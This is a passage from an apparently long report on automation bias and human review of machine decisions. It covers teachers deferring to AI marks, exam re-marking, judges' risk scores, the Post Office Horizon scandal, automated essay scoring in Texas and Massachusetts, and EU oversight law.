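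A small share of teachers could produce an effect of this size. If one teacher in 15 kept the AI's 5 but would have changed a colleague's 5 to an 8, the averages would differ by 0.2. They would also differ by 0.2 if every teacher raised the AI's mark slightly less than a colleague's. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article from Megalokonomou's own university, says teachers were less likely to correct the AI's mark. But the experiment mainly measured how far teachers' marks were from the fair one, and the averages alone don't show how many teachers made a correction.

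In the lenient case the label made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the interval for the lenient case includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. Goulas and colleagues do report a statistically significant difference between the two cases when they analysed all the teachers together.

The finding depends heavily on separating harsh marks from lenient ones. Averaged over both cases, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by only about 0.04 points. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the plan registered before the experiment, describes 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label. The public part of the plan does not mention harsh and lenient cases, although the registry also holds non-public information about the trial. The result would be more convincing if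 it held in a repeat of the experiment that publicly registered the split in advance.

### The pull of any mark

Labelling the 5 as a colleague's or the AI's had a smaller effect than the 5 itself. In the harsh case, teachers who saw a colleague's 5 removed on average about 54% of the three-point error, and those who saw the AI's 5 removed about 47%. In the lenient case, the figures were lower, at 36% for a colleague's 5 and 40% for the AI's. These percentages assume that nearly all the marks fell between the 5 and the fair mark. Teachers left about half the error or more in place, even though the right answer was effectively printed beside the work.

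Most of the error teachers left in the mark had little to do with AI. In the harsh case, 1.584 points of error remained when the mark was labelled as coming from AI, and 1.384 points, or 87% of that, remained when it was labelled as coming from a colleague. Only the other 0.2 points reflect extra deference to the machine. In Anna's case the software was too lenient, giving 14 to an essay worth 9. On this evidence, a colleague's 14 might have moved her just as far.

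The experiment can't show how much of that 1.384 was due to anchoring, because no group of teachers marked the work without seeing a 5. Some teachers may have disagreed about the fair mark. Several wrote in the survey that they take a student's circumstances into account, such as illness or abuse at home, and a teacher who never gives less than 4 to a student who has tried would be two points from the fair mark in the lenient case even without an anchor. Such generosity would also help to explain why teachers corrected harsh marks more fully than lenient ones, but not why they stopped short of 8 in the harsh case. Anchoring is more likely to explain that, although a few teachers may have thought the one wrong part deserved a heavier penalty.

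Studies of exam marking offer cleaner evidence of anchoring, from real scripts, though they involved only human marks and no computers. In Murphy's *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), two senior examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts, half of which had the first examiner's marks and comments removed. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, reports that the new marks differed from the original ones by 5.51 on average when the examiners could not see the originals, and by 2.74 when they could. A 2007 study of English and classical Greek papers, which Ofqual also cites, found a similar pattern, with the average difference falling from about 2 marks to 0.67.

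Closer agreement doesn't have to mean worse marking. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* points out that a second examiner who sees the first one's notes may be learning from them or may be swayed by them. Ofqual tested this with 32 examiners and scripts that had already been sent back for checking. Examiners who reviewed a script with the original mark in view came closer to its "true score" than examiners who marked it afresh on their own, even though Ofqual calculated the true score by averaging those fresh marks, which should have favoured the examiners who gave them. Pairs of examiners who marked separately and then agreed on a mark came closest.

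A competent examiner's first mark gives a teacher a second opinion, and moving towards it can cancel out some of the teacher's own error. The 5 in the Greek experiment was the same whether the work deserved an 8 or a 2, so it contained no information about the work, and any movement towards it did harm. A real program's marks are somewhere between these two in how informative they are. Whether Anna should adjust her mark towards the program's depends on how good the program is and whether its mistakes differ from hers.

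### Which teachers deferred more

In the harsh case, some groups of teachers responded to the AI label more than others. The adjusted difference between the labels was 0.463 for teachers under 51, 0.442 for those with a postgraduate degree, 0.533 for humanities teachers and 0.486 for those who rated their technological skill highly. The difference was small and not statistically significant for older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological skill lower. It didn't vary significantly with gender or teaching experience. In the lenient case, the label made no significant difference in any group.

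Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that teachers who promote AI in their schools could be the worst at spotting its mistakes. The paper is more cautious and notes that the confidence intervals for some of the contrasting groups overlap. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another may still be the same size in both. The groups probably share members too, since younger teachers may also be more confident with technology, so the four findings could be only one or two. The group labels are also relative. The median teacher rated their technological skill at 4 on a scale from −5 to +5, so the "less confident" half must include many people who thought they were quite good with technology.

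The result for humanities teachers is the most relevant to essay marking. Goulas and colleagues suggest that people may defer more when the marking criteria are ambiguous, as they often are in the humanities. But the list determined the fair mark in every subject, so this task was no more ambiguous for a teacher of Ancient Greek than for a teacher of mathematics. If ambiguity explains the result, it must do so through habits that humanities teachers bring to the task, such as readily believing that another marker has seen something they missed.

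### Did strictness make the AI look competent?

The teachers did not think highly of machine marking. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.33, although 48% used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Megalokonomou commented that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulator relied heavily on an aid while underestimating its reliability.

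To explain the effect of the label, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate whoever had given the 5 on ability, responsibility, fairness, good intent, and whether they could follow the reasoning behind the mark. The researchers then estimated how much of the effect passed through each rating. This is called mediation analysis, and for one rating it comes down to a product:

indirect effect = a × b

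Here a is how much the rating changes when the label says "AI" instead of "colleague", and b is how much the teacher's distance from the fair mark changes with each extra point of rating, with the label held constant. In the harsh case, the indirect effect was 0.218 for ability and 0.143 for responsibility, or about 73% and 48% of the total effect of 0.300. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the researchers analysed the ratings separately, and teachers who rated a marker highly on one quality tended to do so on the others.

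Goulas and colleagues conclude that the AI label made the marker seem more able, which led teachers to leave its harsh mark alone. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that when the AI is strict, "people read that as competence". But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's in both cases. If so, perceived ability can explain why they left the harsh mark alone only if teachers who thought less of the marker corrected it less, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation.

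The lenient case does not have this problem. Teachers rated the AI's ability lower, and those who rated a marker's ability higher corrected less of its error. So a was negative and b was positive, and their product is negative, as the paper reports (−0.285). On this account, teachers' lower opinion of the AI helped them to correct it.

Teachers' ratings of ability do not seem to support the explanation for the harsh case. Goulas and colleagues note that the AI was rated below a human colleague by a smaller margin there than in the lenient case, and they take this as a sign that harshness signals competence. But the AI was still rated lower, and the mediation analysis compares it with a colleague who was equally harsh. The margin also seems to have shrunk because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one. Goulas and colleagues themselves report that teachers' ratings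 of the AI did not change with the direction of its error, and these ratings should have risen if strictness had made it look competent.

The paper's main tables give only the product of a and b, so they don't show where the contradiction arises. The sign of a may have changed when the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong. In any case, the teachers gave their ratings after their marks, so someone who had kept the 5 might have rated its source more kindly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. The finding that the label has an effect doesn't depend on this analysis, because it rests on random assignment, but the cause of the effect remains unknown. Perhaps teachers suppose that a severe colleague was in a bad mood but that a severe machine must be following a rule, though nobody has tested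 this.

### From a checklist to an essay

Real marking differs from the survey in ways that could strengthen or weaken deference. Most obviously, no one gives Anna a list of which parts of an essay are right. She has to read the essay, often late in a large pile, and may never discover that the software's mark is wrong. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible errors are even less likely to detect subtle ones.

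An answer key also makes it easier to check a machine. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that grading divided a small group of teachers more than any lesson-preparation task did. One teacher accepted AI marking for multiple-choice questions, but for other work only if the AI had the full rubric. Even a full rubric leaves much of an essay's mark to judgement, so a teacher who disagrees with the program has less evidence that its mark is wrong.

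On the other hand, the survey gave teachers little reason to be careful. There was no real student, the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and the typical teacher finished all 21 questions in about seven minutes. Some may have barely looked at the list, in which case they showed weak automation bias (failing to check) rather than strong bias (checking and deferring anyway). In a school, a teacher knows the student, has to defend the mark to parents, and would gradually learn the faults of a program she used every week. Students are also much more likely to complain about a mark that is too low than one that is too high, so a school would probably hear about harsh errors first.

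Anchoring is probably at least as strong for essays as it was in the survey, since the examiners in the re-marking studies were senior and had real scripts in front of them, yet their marks still shifted a long way towards a mark they could see. The additional effect of the AI label is harder to predict because it was small, appeared in only one direction, and came from a single encounter with a machine the teachers knew nothing about.

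Machines err in both directions, which also affects how much the harsh case matters in practice. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, language models marked physics essays about 14 points out of 100 lower than human markers did, unless the researchers first showed the models some marked examples. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that the AI's marks on handwritten university exams were 0.68 higher on average than a human's.

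The same program can also make both kinds of error. The ChatGPT models marked strong bioscience essays too low and weak ones too high. If they gave a 67 to an essay worth 80 and a teacher removed about half of the error, as the Greek teachers did, the student would still lose six or seven marks. A weak student would keep some undeserved marks, so the final marks would still be bunched too closely together, though less than the program's.

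### Markers working with a mostly accurate program

The mark in the Greek experiment was always wrong, so the experiment could measure only the harm of deferring to it. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that was mostly right. Five experienced English teachers and ten trainee teachers with no marking experience each marked 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They then saw the program's scores, its confidence in each one and its written explanations, and could revise their own marks. The researchers used quadratic weighted kappa to measure how closely marks agreed with the essays' original exam marks.

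| Markers | Kappa alone | Kappa after seeing the program's output |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.526 | 0.661 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.712 | 0.773 |
| Program | 0.730 | – |

The trainees clearly improved. Xiao and colleagues say that the program raised them to expert level, because their aided kappa was not significantly different from the experts' unaided one. With so few markers, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The trainees' main problem was under-reliance, since they would have matched the exam marks better by copying the program's scores.

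The experts' aided kappa was higher than both their own unaided kappa and the program's, which is what schools would hope for when teachers work with a machine. But the experts' improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Everyone marked alone first and with the program second, so part of any gain may have come from rereading the essays. Xiao and colleagues had also trained the program on other essays from the same set of exams, so it had learned to predict the kind of marks used as the standard. Experts who moved towards the program's marks would tend to agree better with that standard, whether or not it was the best measure of the writing.

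The experts' marks also became more alike after they saw the program's output, which Xiao and colleagues count as a benefit. It may be one, but five people who all move towards the same number will agree more closely even if that number is wrong. To know whether the closer agreement reflects better marking, we would need to see how the experts marked the essays that the program got wrong. Xiao and colleagues call their experiment a pilot and leave the question of when unreliable output misleads markers to later work. Their program was built on a small model from 2024, so its accuracy does not show what current systems can do.

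The Chinese and Greek results are compatible. A marker who moves part of the way towards a program's score will usually become more accurate if the program is good, and less accurate if it is wrong. The procedure may also have mattered, because the Chinese markers gave a mark before they saw the program's, while the Greek teachers saw the 5 before giving their own.

A larger and more recent study, *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI's comments rather than its marks. In this randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, teaching assistants could adopt, edit or discard the AI's suggested feedback on student essays. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* reports that the 354 students revised their essays better when the assistants had the AI's help. The improvement was comparable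 to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements about whether an essay met the rubric. That figure doesn't show whether they were checking properly. If 88% of the judgements were right, the assistants may have caught every mistake, but if 98% were right, they must have rejected many correct ones. Lu and colleagues also found that students' revisions improved more when assistants adopted more of the AI's suggestions. This is some evidence that following the AI helped, but the number of suggestions each assistant adopted was not randomly assigned, and the AI may have made better suggestions for some essays than for others.

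Two registered trials could fill the main gaps in the Greek experiment, but neither registry entry reports results. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to recruit 1,500 teachers and have them mark several short pieces of work with no suggested mark, with an AI's mark, or with an AI's mark and a one-sentence reason. The group with no suggestion would let the researchers measure anchoring directly. Some of the AI's marks were to be right and others wrong, which would show whether teachers can tell them apart. But the trial has no colleague's mark for comparison, so it cannot retest the effect of the label.

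*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would each mark a real handwritten script. It was expected to finish in July 2026. A third of the teachers would have no AI, a third an ordinary chatbot, and a third an assistant designed to be either consistently fair or consistently harsh. The name on the script would also vary, to test whether teachers mark the same work differently for different students and whether the AI reduces or increases that bias.

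## Human review of machine decisions in courts, public offices and examinations

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human review, in which a person checks a machine's output before or after it takes effect. The review may cover every decision, a sample, or only those that somebody complains about.

Suppose an exam board hires Anna, an experienced teacher, to confirm 200 of its software's essay scores in a three-hour session. She has 54 seconds for each essay, and she must fill in a form to change a score but not to accept one. If she clicks "confirm" 200 times, the board can truthfully say that an experienced teacher approved every mark. This is formal review, which requires only that a person sign off on the result. Review is effective only if the reviewer has the time, information, skill and authority to change a wrong result, and sometimes does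 so.

Human overseers are often short of time. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that they have many cases to get through on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

### What an override rate hides

The easiest thing to count is the override rate, the share of a machine's outputs that reviewers change. A low rate can mean that the machine is nearly always right or that nobody is really checking. Here are two invented exam boards, each with 1,000 essays, whose reviewers never spoil a correct score:

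| | Good software, careful reviewer | Poor software, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores from the software | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong scores the reviewer corrects | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong scores that remain | 0 | 180 |

An auditor could tell the boards apart by taking 100 of the scores that each reviewer accepted and having other markers score those essays without seeing the earlier marks. The auditor would find no errors at the first board and about 18 at the second. Records of review times and comparisons between reviewers would also help. If two people receive randomly assigned essays and one changes 10% of the scores while the other changes almost none, at least one of them is reviewing badly.

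A high override rate doesn't show that review is working either, because reviewers can also replace correct scores with wrong ones. The auditor therefore needs to check the changed scores too.

### Judges with risk scores

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges see a risk score predicting whether some convicted people will offend again. The judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they also systematically departed from the associated recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

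In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. They trace part of the disappointing result to leniency towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may agree entirely with the prediction. Such an override neither corrects nor introduces an error, because the score only predicts reoffending, while the judge is also weighing blame.

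The statistician Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores arrested people on the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula combines these scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return. The judge saw the assessment in a random selection of cases and decided the others without it.

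It is hard to tell whether the assessment improved the judge's decisions, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the randomisation to get round this. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people. Without the assessment, the judge gives signature bonds to 700, of whom 140 offend and 560 do not. With it, the judge gives them to 680, of whom 130 offend and 550 do not. The assessment has prevented ten mistaken releases. It has also led to ten more people getting cash bail unnecessarily, by this reasoning:

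unnecessary bail = (people who would have behaved well on a signature bond) − (people who got one and behaved well)

The first quantity is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. The method is less exact for the assessment used alone, because when the assessment recommends a signature bond and the judge imposed cash bail, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. The researchers can then only give a range for how well the assessment would have done.

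In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following them automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, and would have tended to impose unnecessary cash bail on non-white people more often than on white people. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, which was probably a good thing given how it performed.

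*Triage Score* (2026) applies similar methods to a second trial, in Utah, where the researchers could also see all the information that the judges had. It proposes scoring how much difference a decision would make, instead of only how risky a person is. If someone is likely to miss a court date whatever the judge decides, a high risk score is a poor reason for imposing bail.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may be better placed than most reviewers to resist a machine's advice, because they hear from lawyers, have clear authority and announce their decisions in public. No one has tested whether these conditions explain the modest effects, and the review finds large gaps in what is known about how judges differ in their responses.

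### Officials who defer selectively

Reviewers can do harm even if they do not generally defer to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed people a prediction of teachers' performance, which they attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. The prediction contradicted other evidence. In the first experiment, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

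The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

The third experiment, with civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but also no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud after relying partly on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of officials from before the scandal, and some officials may have given the answer they knew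 was expected. The experimental evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from members of the public, not from officials.

If reviewers correct errors more often for one group than for another, an overall override rate will conceal it. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts poor performance for 50 minority teachers and 50 others, and reviewers correct 20 of the errors about minority teachers and 40 of the errors about the others. They have corrected 60% of the errors overall, which looks respectable, but they have also created a gap between two groups that the algorithm treated equally badly.

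In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow interviewed front-line public servants who used algorithmic tools. Most said they combined the tool with their own judgement, a smaller number said they ignored it, and few said they deferred to it. But interviews are a weak test of deference because people may not notice when they defer, as the pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire suggest.

### The Post Office and Horizon

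Deference to software accounts for only part of what went wrong in the British Post Office scandal, which Kahn and colleagues present as a case of automation bias. Post offices began using Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money and demanded repayment.

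The sub-postmasters formally reviewed Horizon's figures, because they had to declare their accounts at the end of each trading period. But they could not see enough of the underlying data to trace a discrepancy, and they could not register a dispute on the screen. To open the next day, some declared figures they did not believe. The Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

Helpline staff, auditors and investigators also had chances to question Horizon's figures. Many assumed that the system was right and that the sub-postmaster was dishonest or careless, which looks like deference to a machine. But they also worked for an organisation that wanted its money back and had spent heavily on the system, so it is hard to say how much of their confidence came from trust in the computer.

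The courts relied on Horizon partly because the law required them to presume that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, prosecutors in England who used computer evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed that rule and judges went back to the earlier presumption. Judges who applied it were following the law, whatever they thought of computers. Defendants therefore had to find evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held nearly all of it.

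The Post Office did not always disclose evidence of faults in its Horizon accounting system when it prosecuted sub-postmasters. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon when she stood trial for theft in 2010. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that made branch accounts disagree with central records, and notes of the discussion recorded a warning that it could affect court cases about Horizon's reliability. The jury did not hear about the bug, and Misra went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that its expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known bugs. Lawyers for the convicted sub-postmasters did not see that advice until 2020.

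Excessive trust in Horizon cannot explain why people who knew of its faults kept quiet about them. Teaching investigators about automation bias might have led some to look harder for errors, but it would not have shifted the burden of proof or opened Fujitsu's files. That required a civil action by more than 500 sub-postmasters. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

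### Texas: who reads the essays

Texas has used a scoring engine to mark most written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR, since December 2023. The redesigned tests include essays in every grade, and officials estimated that marking everything by hand would cost an extra $15–20 million a year. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine marks every answer in English first, and at least a quarter of them then go to trained human markers. People mark all the answers in Spanish.

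Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports on 9,690,388 short answers and essays from that spring's reading and writing tests. Its detailed counts show why answers went to a person:

| Reason | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Engine flagged the answer as unusual | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Engine had low confidence in its score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
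| All answers sent to people | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

The engine alone decided the other 71.8%. When an answer goes to a human marker, the marker does not see the engine's score, and the marker's score is final. Hiding the engine's score avoids the anchoring that affected the Greek teachers, and the random check supplies the kind of blind sample an auditor needs. The agency reports that the engine met its standards for agreement with human markers on every question. The engine performed poorly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests the agency was right to send those to people.

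The random check has a weakness because the agency also used some of its answers to retrain the engine during the testing period. A comparison over the whole random sample therefore includes answers the engine had already learned from. Better evidence comes from the roughly 15% of the retraining answers that the developers held back from training.

Some essays automatically scored zero without a human reading: those of eight words or fewer, and those in which at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage, question or instructions. These two rules gave zeros to about 15% of third-grade essays. Many probably deserved them, but if a child copied out a long quotation and added a sensible sentence, the zero would be reconsidered only if somebody asked for a rescore.

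### What rescoring showed

A parent or school district in Texas can ask for a person to rescore an answer on the state's STAAR tests. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), this costs $50 if the score stays the same and is free if it changes. The score cannot go down. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 did. Statewide, districts had submitted roughly 21,600 of more than three million reading tests by late July 2025, and scores had changed on about 28% of those submitted.

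These percentages are a poor measure of how often the engine is wrong. Suppose that the engine and a human marker are equally good but differ on 40% of essays, half the time in each direction. If a district submitted essays at random, 20% of the scores would rise and none would fall. In practice, districts choose essays that they think deserve higher scores, so a rate of 28% could arise without any special fault in the engine.

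A better test would compare rescoring results for answers marked by the engine with those for answers marked by people. A state official told one superintendent that rescoring requests had covered both kinds, but the newspaper gives no separate figures.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss because about 85% of the roughly 450 tests that Dallas submitted came back with higher scores, as did about 70% of those submitted statewide. In nearly 40% of the Dallas cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. The marking scheme can turn a small disagreement into a rise of that size. Markers give up to three points for ideas and two for conventions such as spelling, and the final score either doubles these or adds two markers' scores together. An essay with zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions. If the engine gives an essay zero and human markers think it barely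 deserves one point each for ideas and conventions, the score goes from 0 to 4. This could explain the size of the rises, but not why so many scores rose.

Whatever caused the score changes, they helped students. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 submitted tests received higher scores after review. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing it, which allowed some of them to avoid a remedial class. These students benefited because their district was willing to pay. The principal doubted that parents at the school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 on an appeal.

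Several school districts argued in court that automated scoring had made the 2024 tests unreliable. The Texas Fifteenth Court of Appeals dismissed the claim in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The judges accepted that rescoring could show whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". The state had called testing experts, while the districts offered only the concerns of experienced school administrators, which the court did not treat as evidence of unreliability.

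The court ruled on whether the districts could sue the state's education commissioner, not on whether the engine was accurate. A dissenting judge would have given the districts a chance to obtain more data, but the majority objected that the districts would be "fishing in a pond containing millions of test answers". Outsiders who suspect that a scoring system is faulty can therefore be refused the data they need to support their claim because the claim is not yet supported.

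Texas has since made some rescoring automatic. A 2025 law, House Bill 8, requires certain reading and writing tests to be rescored by hand from the 2027–28 school year. A new testing system will replace STAAR that same year, according to Raise Your Hand Texas' *Statement on the Passage of House Bill 8* (2025). The Texas Education Agency (2026) says it began early, with the December 2025 tests, and now rescores essays whenever a student is within one point of the next performance level. These students no longer have to complain or pay a fee, but a student whose essay wrongly received a zero may be too far below the boundary to qualify.

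The Texas Tribune reports that about 27,200 students gained credit in a larger correction in September 2026, after experts reviewed answers of a word or short phrase. Fixed rules, not the engine, had scored these answers. The rules could reject a misspelling such as "ferst" for "first", which the experts could accept. Five districts and nine schools received better state ratings as a result.

### Massachusetts: a zero that should have been a six

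Massachusetts also has a computer mark its state test essays, and in 2025 the computer gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, traces the discovery to a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, who noticed in mid-July that some students' preliminary scores did not fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had scored zero out of seven, and Crocker-Roberge gave it a six.

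The district told the state, and the state's contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays by early August. Officials blamed a temporary technical issue and said it affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That average doesn't match the total of 1,400 essays, which works out to nearly ten per district.

The state had people read 10% of the essays as a check on the computer. If the errors were spread evenly, human markers should have seen about 140 of them. But those 140 would have been scattered among some 75,000 double-marked essays and would have lowered the overall rate of agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points. The overall rate can therefore stay high while a few students get absurd scores. To find those scores, someone has to look at the largest disagreements individually, and the state has not said whether anyone did.

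Unlike the official markers, the Lowell teacher knew what these students could normally do and had both the essays and the scores to compare. The error was also conspicuous. If it had turned sixes into fives, or zeros into sixes, the teacher might never have reported it.

Massachusetts still uses automated scoring. The state Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, updated in September 2025, keeps the 10% check for grades 3–8 and says that a person also reads every grade 10 essay. New tests for grades 3–8 begin in spring 2027, and the department's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Revised MCAS Grades 3–8 ELA Tests*, updated in November 2026, says that computers and people will continue to share the marking.

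The revision also replaces essays in grades 3–5 with answers of one or two paragraphs. The department will continue to make individual students' essays available, but not these shorter answers. Unless the department provides another way, teachers of those grades will therefore be unable to catch such an error as the Lowell teacher did.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence,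 training, authority and support.

Together these articles come close to describing effective review, but they include no test of whether it works. Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, since the pilots obeyed the false fire warning even though they knew better. A school could train Anna, give her authority to change scores and warn her about automation bias, yet never find out how many wrong scores she accepts.

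Anna's software would count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes. The Act makes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, and its preamble gives the example of a program that checks a teacher's marks for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. The full duties therefore apply if the program scores an essay first and asks Anna to confirm, but they may not if it only queries marks she has already given.

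None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems, including those used in education. The rules for some other high-risk systems will follow in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not change.

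Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

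Because the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, organisations have an incentive to add a human reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections just by setting up a human review department. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to close this gap with guidance that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

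Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one company ran the machine and another made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA declined to give details and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to.

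SCHUFA makes the override rate relevant to whether Article 22 applies. A bank officer who accepts every score might be careless, or might have checked each one and found it sound. For Article 22, that difference may matter less than the fact that the score settles the outcome. The ruling did not say how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing on it strongly, so an exam board whose markers change 2% of a program's scores could not be sure whether it met that test.

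### Is weak review better than none?

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence mostly suggests they cannot. Under such a policy, an agency can defend a faulty or controversial system by pointing to the person who checks it, and when the system does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

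The argument depends on review changing what an agency is willing to adopt. If the agency would have bought the software anyway, a weak reviewer who catches a few errors is a small improvement. If the promise of review persuades a hesitant agency or public to accept the software, the few errors caught must be weighed against all the errors that would not have happened without it. Green's survey shows that governments widely promise review, but not how often the promise changes the decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American plans for government AI, which makes the question more pressing.

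Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. This would put the burden on the agency, whereas in Texas it fell on the districts that doubted the engine.

Texas already had a kind of institutional check, since state law requires independent experts to find the tests valid and reliable. That helped the state in court, but experts who approve a system in advance cannot tell whether it will give one child in Lowell a zero. People need to be able to take a complaint about a particular result to someone who can change it. Appeals are also easier to do well than routine checks, because the reviewer has one case instead of hundreds and usually a specific reason to suspect a mistake.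 Even if appeals corrected very few errors, people would still have some claim to an answer from an official who can be held responsible for it.

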